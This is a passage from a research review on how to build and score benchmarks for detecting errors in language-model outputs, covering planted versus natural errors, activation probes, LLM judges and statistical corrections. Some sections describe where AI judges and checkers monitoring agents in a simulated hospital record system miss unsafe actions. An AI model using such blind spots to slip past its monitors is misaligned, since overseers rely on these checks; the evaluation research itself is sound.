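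Tsui gives figures on each set for two models, and both had a smaller blind spot on the real errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 97% on GPT-4.1's errors and 89% on the real ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 69% and 32%. The problems also differed between the sets, so the source of the errors may not be the reason.

Tsui also tested models on their own errors, taken partly from ProcessBench. The formula isn't useful here because the model left all of these errors uncorrected, so its success rate within its own answer is zero by definition and the blind spot is always 100%. Tsui instead measured the share of its own errors that a model corrected when they appeared in a user's message, which was only 4.3% to 10.8%.

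So the models failed to correct about nine in ten of their own errors even when the errors seemed to be someone else's. One likely reason is that planted errors often occur in problems the model can solve, while its own errors are concentrated in problems it can't. Tsui interprets the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. But some of these corrections could be lucky second attempts. Asking the question again without showing the wrong answer would help to show how many were.

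Neither figure estimates how often models correct themselves in ordinary use. As Tsui acknowledges, the 64.5% depends on the controlled design. The set of models' own errors leaves out every mistake a model noticed and fixed before finishing.

The blind spot also depends on how a model was trained. It was small or negative for reasoning models, which learn from long solutions that often reconsider earlier steps. In the other models, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every test item contained an error, so this doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

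### When every fault is injected

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used planted errors to study what a model's activations reveal. They wrote templates for 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted errors in an earlier answer. A result might be off by one, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, or calculated with the wrong operation or with 100 − *p* percent instead of *p*. Later steps continued from the wrong value, as in the sticker example.

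Goel and colleagues trained probes on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of which they also tested in a "thinking" mode. The probes separated prompts with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. When used to predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, the same probes had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The researchers conclude that the models encode the planted error but don't use that information in what they write.

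The high AUROC shows that the probes can recognize a wrong number planted in the prompt, but not that they can recognize the models' own mistakes. Those were common. Even with a clean prompt, the models reached the right final answer only 23% to 31% of the time, and 12.8% in thinking mode. The probes never had to detect these mistakes, and the clean prompts that led to them counted as error-free examples.

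The low AUROC is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A chain counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong after the planted error and right without it. At least 69% of the chains went wrong even without the planted error, so they couldn't count as failures. Most of the comparison group probably ended in wrong answers too, so a probe that perfectly separated right final answers from wrong ones could do badly on this test.

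Some of the detection may also come from surface cues, such as an unusual number or the wrong unit. When Goel and colleagues averaged the representations of all the tokens in the prompt, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at the embedding layer. The model has not yet combined any tokens at that layer, so the average reflects only which tokens are present.

The probes also detected types of error left out of their training. After training on the other four types, their AUROC on off-by-one errors was 0.92 to 0.99, so they probably had not just memorized the signs of each type. However, the numbers in the templates come from fixed lists, so adding one could produce values that correct chains rarely contain. Testing the probes on the models' own wrong steps would avoid this problem.

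### Bugs in code

Software engineers have planted errors in code since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are. In mutation testing, a program makes many small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Engineers then count how many of the altered copies, called mutants, their tests catch.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants, which are small errors planted in code, with 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real bugs, a test that exposed the bug also caught additional mutants of the usual kinds. Many of the remaining bugs involved a faulty algorithm, which is closer to misreading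 a problem than to a slip in arithmetic.

This suggests that planted errors can be useful for comparing detectors even if they don't look like real ones, as long as the detectors that catch more of them also catch more real errors. The precedent from mutation testing is weaker for detectors trained on planted errors, because they can learn the style of whoever wrote the errors, which an ordinary software test can't do.

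In OpenAI's 2024 paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them, which gave the researchers a known answer for each one. The researchers also tested critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a human reviewer had already noticed.

On the naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the models' critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. Models trained with planted bugs could therefore also do well on real ones, at least those that people can find. The natural set couldn't include bugs that no reviewer had noticed. Such mistakes do exist, since the models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

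*OptArgus* comes closer to the clean comparison described above. It tests detectors on mathematical models of optimization problems and the code that solves them. Its researchers planted 1,266 errors, one at a time, in 484 correct examples. They also had 13 systems attempt the same problems, and experts labeled all 6,292 results. Expert labels were necessary because a program can be wrong and still return the right number. Depending on the system, up to 31.1% of the results with the right optimal value still contained an error.

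The paper compares two detectors based on the same language model. One checks everything in a single pass, and the other, also called OptArgus, divides the work among specialized agents.

| Test | Single pass | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct examples: share flagged | 52% | 15% |
| Planted errors: first diagnosis names the right broad category | 72% | 77% |
| Planted errors: first diagnosis names the exact type | 34% | 40% |
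| Natural results: F1 for detecting any error | 0.52 | 0.62 |

OptArgus did better on both kinds of error. This is encouraging but weak evidence that planted errors rank detectors correctly, because with only two detectors, the two rankings would agree half the time by chance. The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable, since the tests on planted errors measure diagnosis and the last row measures detection.

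The single-pass detector's first diagnosis was in the right category for 72% of the planted errors, but on the natural set it may detect errors no better than flagging every result would. Its F1 there was 0.52. Experts assigned 2,464 category labels to the natural results, and one result can have several, so between 18% and 39% of the results contained an error. Flagging every result would therefore give an F1 between 0.30 and 0.56.

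The two sets probably also have different mixes of errors, which can change a detector's score even if it detects each type equally well in both sets. The list used for planting has 18 types of error in the objective (what the program should maximize or minimize) and 18 in the variables. In the natural results, experts found 92 objective errors and 1,126 variable errors.

### Actions in a hospital record system

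Some errors can't be seen in an agent's final answer. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) studied agents that look up test results and place orders in a simulated medical record system. Ghafouri planted errors in copies of 193 action sequences that had passed two automatic checks, producing 416 faulty sequences. The planted errors included a dose ten times too high and an order placed without a required laboratory check.

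Each faulty sequence has a correct original, so Ghafouri could score a judge by the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of originals it flagged. A judge that flagged everything would score zero. Six language models acted as judges. Given only the final answer, they scored about zero on average and flagged 56% of the correct sequences. Given the actions, the system's responses and the agent's reasoning, they scored 0.75 on average.

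Planting errors also showed what each evaluation method misses. The table shows the share of planted errors that each of three methods caught. The grader is the benchmark's scoring program, and the checker applies rules to each step.

| Planted error | Grader | Checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong clinical code | 100% | 0% | 100% |
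| Misreported test result | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The judges did poorly on misreported values partly because their standards differed from those behind the labels. In a review of 40 cases that judges had called safe, nine of the explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Labeling a planted mistake "wrong" doesn't establish that it is serious enough to flag.

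Ghafouri then looked for natural errors in 1,260 unmodified runs by two agents. The grader accepted 587 runs, and the checker flagged nine of those (1.5%). In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision.

The planted errors had predicted this weakness well, since the grader missed every skipped laboratory check. But the natural errors differed somewhat from the planted ones. The planted version deletes the check but keeps the order, whereas these agents skipped the check and placed no order.

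The 1.5% also counts only errors that the checker's rules can find. The grader and the checker together caught all the planted errors, but an agent could make a kind of mistake that nobody planted and that neither method covers. The paper doesn't report how many of the nine natural errors the language-model judges would have caught, so we don't know whether they do as well on natural errors as on planted ones. Ghafouri leaves a fuller study of natural errors to future work.

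Good results on planted errors could also make the judges look more useful than they are. Ghafouri estimates that, at an error rate of 1%, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

### Errors inserted in scientific papers

For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each identified a paper's main claims and rewrote passages to undermine them. This method doesn't require a fixed list of error types, so the errors can suit each paper's content. The benchmark contains 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error, 448 with errors by Gemini and 265 with errors by GPT-5. The papers come from a pool of 623, so some appear twice with different errors.

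The best detector, GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors when it could highlight up to ten passages per paper, and 9.0% when only its first choice counted. Xi and colleagues had removed the easy errors, so these figures don't estimate its recall on planted errors in general. After an initial screening, they asked the model that had inserted each error to find it, and discarded the error if the model succeeded. At this stage, GPT-5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 errors it had inserted. It later scored 30.9% on those that remained in the benchmark, under somewhat different conditions.

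This kind of filtering makes a benchmark harder but moves it further from any natural mix of errors. It can also change how hard errors from different sources seem. All five detectors found fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, but the screening was also much stricter for GPT-5, keeping 7% of its errors compared with 39% of Gemini's.

The five detectors ranked in the same order for both inserting models when each detector could highlight ten passages, so the choice of inserting model affected the scores more than the ranking. But both sets of errors came from the same procedure, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold for natural errors.

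The natural counterpart to planted errors would be mistakes that researchers make in their own papers, but few of those are labeled. Xi and colleagues describe a dataset by Son and colleagues of 91 human-annotated errors from 83 real papers. Withdrawn papers supply more examples, but their withdrawal notes often don't specify the error. The 91 errors are too few to replace the 713 planted ones, but running the same five detectors on them would show whether GPT-5 still came first.

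## How should an error set be built, checked and reported?

The right error set depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Constructed errors are useful for studying faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Suppose an agent in a hospital record system makes mistakes in 2% of its actions, and 1% of those mistakes are orders for tenfold overdoses. A researcher would have to judge about 500,000 actions to find 100 such orders, but could plant 100 in a few days. The researcher could use the planted orders to test whether a detector flags overdoses like these, but not to estimate how often the agent orders them or how many of the detector's warnings would be false.

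Constructed errors also allow controlled comparisons. To test whether a detector is better at finding a wrong name than a missing "not", a researcher can put each error into the same 200 sentences. Natural errors of the two types would occur in different sentences, which could differ in length, topic and difficulty.

To support a claim about how a model performs in use, researchers need the model's own outputs. They should collect these outputs from a random sample of users' requests, with the same prompts and settings that users have, and have people or a well-checked model judge them.

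If natural errors are too few, induced errors are the next best choice. Belikova and Rykov warn that induced sets contain too many of the failures that their setup produces. In PsiloQA, for example, models answered without the relevant passage, so they had to guess and couldn't misread it. A detector that did well on PsiloQA might therefore miss misreadings. Judging even a small random sample of ordinary answers would show which kinds of error the induced set lacks.

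### How many answers does a researcher have to judge?

The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of errors, not the number of answers. If *n* answers have an error rate of *p*, and the detector's recall is *R*, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(*R*(1 − *R*) / (*np*))

on either side of the estimate. At an error rate of 10%, 1,000 judged answers yield about 100 errors, and a recall of 0.80 has an interval of about 8 percentage points either way. At an error rate of 2%, the same precision takes 5,000 answers. At the $3.50 per response that Mishra and colleagues paid their annotators, the cost rises from $3,500 to $17,500. Halving the interval would take four times as many answers in either case.

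The false positive rate is much easier to estimate, because most answers are right. With 900 right answers, the interval around a rate of 15% extends 2.3 points either way.

One hundred errors are enough for a rough estimate of overall recall but not for much else. If 15 of them are of one type and the detector catches 12 of those, its recall for that type is 0.80, give or take 20 points. Comparing detectors is also difficult. Suppose one detector catches ten errors that a second misses, and the second catches five that the first misses. The first detector's recall is five points higher, but a gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if the two were equally good.

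### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

A model judge can label 10,000 answers for less than $100 at the price Rykov and colleagues paid, but its verdicts may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to correct many automatic verdicts with a few human ones. For an error rate, the method is

estimate = judge's rate on the large sample + (people's rate − judge's rate on the checked sample).

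Suppose a judge marks 12% of 10,000 answers wrong. People then check another 500 answers from the same source. The judge marks 12% of these wrong, and people mark 15%. The estimated error rate is 12% + (15% − 12%) = 15%.

The human labels alone would also have given 15%, because the judge flagged the same share of both samples. If the judge had flagged 14% of the 500, that would suggest the checked sample had more errors than usual by chance, and the estimate would be 12% + (15% − 14%) = 13%.

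The uncertainty comes from both samples. If *n* is the number of checked answers and *N* the number with only a judge's verdict, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*σ*²_diff / *n* + *σ*²_judge / *N*),

where *σ*²_diff is the variance of the difference between the human label and the judge's verdict, and *σ*²_judge is the variance of the judge's verdicts. Imagine that the 500 checked answers look like this:

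| | People: wrong | People: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: wrong** | 55 | 5 |
| **Judge: right** | 20 | 420 |

The human label minus the judge's verdict is 1 for the 20 errors that the judge missed, −1 for its five false alarms and 0 for the other 475 answers. The variance of this difference is about 0.049, and the combined estimate is 15% ± 2.0 points. The 500 human labels alone would give ± 3.1 points, and matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 1,170 human labels. The 10,000 verdicts alone would give a narrower interval, 12% ± 0.6 points, but around the wrong value.

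The method assumes that both samples are independent random draws from the same distribution. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, add that which answers people check must not depend on the judge's verdicts or the true labels. If people checked only the answers the judge flagged, they would confirm 55 out of 60 and might conclude that the judge reports slightly too many errors, when it actually reports too few. The researcher also can't adjust the prompt until the judge agrees with people on the 500 answers and then use the same 500 for the correction.

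A poor judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose the judge still flags 60 of the 500 answers, but only 30 of those are really wrong. The interval is then ± 3.4 points, which is wider than without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight *λ*:

estimate = people's rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the checked sample).

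Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *λ* = 0 ignores the judge. For the poor judge, the best weight is about 0.38, which gives an interval of ± 2.9 points.

The same approach can estimate a detector's recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags. A researcher can estimate the share of all answers that are both wrong and flagged, then divide it by the estimated share that are wrong. The researcher can get a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

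### Each model needs its own human labels

A correction calculated by checking the judge on one model's answers can be wrong for another model, because the judge may miss a different share of its errors. Suppose model A, from the example above, has an estimated error rate of 15%. Model B is wrong 20% of the time, but its errors are subtler, so the judge detects only 40% of them and flags about 9% of B's answers. Adding A's correction of three points gives B an error rate of 12%, which makes B look more accurate than A when it is less accurate.

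*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data. It measured judges by Youden's *J*, which is the share of right answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has a *J* of 0. On math questions, Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.64 when it judged Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.67 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B's. On biology questions, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. In biology, reusing one model's correction for the other led to a confident conclusion in favor of the wrong model.

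Mistral Large, the other judge, had a similar gap on biology questions (0.09 and 0.38), so the problem wasn't specific to a judge from one of the compared families. Fiedler's correction uses the judge's two error rates instead of the average difference, but reusing either one can cause a reversal. He recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between models, both with intervals.

### Checks on a detector's score

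The checks below start with the cheapest, and each can expose a different false conclusion.

If a baseline that uses only answer length does as well as the detector, as happened in *The Illusion of Progress*, the detector's score isn't evidence that it responds to the answer's claim. A classifier given only the question shows whether the detector could have done well by recognizing hard questions. One given only the answer shows whether wording alone would have been enough, which matters for a claim that a probe has found something in the model's activations.

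Wording can also reveal which model wrote an answer, which is a problem for error sets that pool answers from several models. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, about half of Llama-2-7B-chat's responses contained errors, compared with about 5% of GPT-4's. Suppose a detector gives every Llama response the same score and every GPT-4 response the same lower score. Its AUROC would be 0.79 on the pooled responses but 0.5 within each model's responses. Researchers should therefore report scores for each model separately.

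*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the best detectors' performance on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data. After the researchers controlled for it, those detectors did no better than simple linear probes.

A baseline helps only if researchers act on its result. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a detector if its AUROC is within 0.05 of that of a baseline that only compares texts. On HaluEval, the baseline scored 0.98 and their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96. But they leave DRIFT unflagged in their table and list its 0.96 as the best result free of artifacts. They do report in the text that DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62 when a model answered HaluEval's questions freely.

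The 0.05 rule is also only a rough guide, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch different errors. A better test is whether the baseline and the detector's score together predict errors better than the baseline alone.

Double annotation, in which two people label the same answers independently, can show whether a detector's low scores come from the detector or from unreliable labels. If people often disagree about which answers are wrong, even an excellent detector will seem to make mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found such disagreement when they built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of three models' answers to questions about supplied documents. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. Even with up to six labels per answer, agreement on the final set was only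 moderate, with a kappa of 0.46.

When two annotators agreed during training, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, this figure would have been at least 92%, so they seem to have shared some mistakes, which double annotation can't reveal.

Scoring a detector against human labels also prevents it from getting credit for repeating a judge's mistakes. In the TRIVIA+ experiments, a model judge agreed with people on 74.9% of answers. A detector made by adding three worked examples to the judge's prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against the judge's verdicts but 0.69 against the human labels.

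A table of scores by training source and test source can show whether a detector has learned to recognize errors or has only learned how one error set was made. The table below gives Hussain and Kantarcioglu's AUROCs for DRIFT on Llama 3.3 70B. HaluBench is a set of questions from several fields, with labels from a model judge.

| Trained on | Tested on HaluEval | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on HaluBench |
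|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The probe that scored 0.80 scored 0.52 on RAGTruth, so a reader who saw only the 0.80 might conclude that it detects hallucinations in general. Results for training and testing on the same set matter too. The probe trained on RAGTruth did worse than chance on RAGTruth itself, so it had learned nothing useful, and its failure on other sets isn't evidence about transfer.

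Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that probes transfer between sets of the same kind but not between constructed and freely generated answers. The table doesn't support this, because the best transfer, from HaluEval to HaluBench, is between a set they class as constructed and one they class as freely generated.

Reporting results by error type makes researchers less likely to conclude that a detector has improved when only the mix of errors has changed, or that it catches dangerous errors because it catches most errors. Belikova and Rykov point out that these results are hard to compare across benchmarks because the categories don't match. RAGTruth sorts errors by whether they contradict the documents or add to them, and by how obvious they are. FavaBench has categories such as wrong entities and wrong relations. A wrong name could be a contradiction or an addition in RAGTruth, so researchers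 who want to compare the two benchmarks by type have to relabel a sample of both with one scheme.

Splitting results into many groups also makes chance findings likely. A researcher who runs 22 independent tests at the usual 5% level has a 68% chance of at least one false positive. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of model judges, examines 22 subsets and acknowledges this problem but does not correct for it.

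Finally, repeating a study on a newer model can show that a finding about "language models" applies only to the models tested. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained probes on 12 models using the same TruthfulQA answers. The AUROC of Azaria and Mitchell's method ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, so a study of one model could have led to quite different conclusions depending on the model. But because every model read the same answers, the experiment doesn't show whether the probes would detect the newer models' own mistakes. Testing that requires collecting and labeling new answers from those models.

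### How far do recent benchmarks follow these practices?

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues examined 23 existing benchmarks for seven properties: natural errors, human test labels, long documents, training labels with realistic mistakes, errors that contradict the source as well as errors that add to it, several models, and several subject areas. None had all seven. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues counted induced errors as natural, and classed only HADES, HaluEval and FaithEval as lacking natural errors. Four other benchmarks don't release the models' answers and labels, so nobody else can test whether length predicts the errors in them.

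TRIVIA+ has all seven properties, but it isn't a random sample of errors. To get enough errors, the researchers kept only questions where the largest model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, meaning it shared very few words with the reference. As a result, about 35% of the set's 3,224 answers are unsupported, a higher share than without the filter, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often the models err.

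The filter may also favor long answers. If it used the F1 version of ROUGE-L, a right answer to a question with a one-word reference would need at least 20 words to pass. The researchers found that detectors' AUROCs differed by no more than 0.05 between answers with different ROUGE scores. This is reassuring, but they couldn't include the answers the filter had removed.

Their main experiment compared detectors on HaluEval's requested hallucinations and on natural errors. The table shows the results for a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. (The share of wrong answers for RAGTruth is for the test set, and follows from the published accuracy, precision and recall.)

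| Benchmark | Answers that are wrong | F1 from flagging everything | Detector's F1 | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.67 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 18% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Some of the difference in F1 comes from the share of wrong answers, but the AUROCs also show that HaluEval is much easier. Longer documents don't fully explain this, because the detector's F1 was still only 0.73 on TRIVIA+ questions with documents under 1,000 characters. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from differences in length or authorship. Baselines given only the length or only the answer would have helped to measure this, but the main comparison includes neither.

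The researchers also chose the detector's threshold on the test data, so its reported F1 is somewhat higher than it would be in use. They did not train the detector on one benchmark and test it on another, leaving that to future work. The benchmark appeared in July 2026, but none of its three models is newer than 2024. The largest is anonymous for legal reasons, so nobody else can collect new answers from it or study its activations.

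Other recent work does better on some of the checks. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested hallucination metrics on 37 models from five families and found that the metrics often disagreed with human judgments. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* includes a table that lists the data, sample, judge and scoring method for every run, and whether the researchers had committed to the analysis in advance. But some of its results depend on a small language model that decides whether a judge's complaint refers to the right part of an answer, and no person checked those decisions. The paper sensibly advises readers to give more weight to the results that don't depend on that model.

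Studies still report uncertainty poorly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that studies with model judges typically give a single number without an interval. An interval that accounts only for the number of answers isn't enough either, as the 12% ± 0.6 points above shows.

Belikova and Rykov recommend that studies report where a detector's training labels came from, how the researchers set its threshold, and how they combined scores for parts of an answer into one verdict. A study should also disclose if a probe read the activations of a model other than the one that wrote the answer.

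The scoring rule needs the same care when a detector marks individual words. Belikova and Rykov treated one person's markings as a detector's output and scored them against other people's markings of the same answers. When they widened the reference from the words that most people had marked to the words that anyone had marked, the F1 for exact matches fell from 0.29 to 0.07. The F1 for a new measure, which counts any marking inside a reference marking as correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.75. But the new measure gives a perfect score to a detector that marks a single character in each error, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting it with a measure of how much of each error the detector marked.
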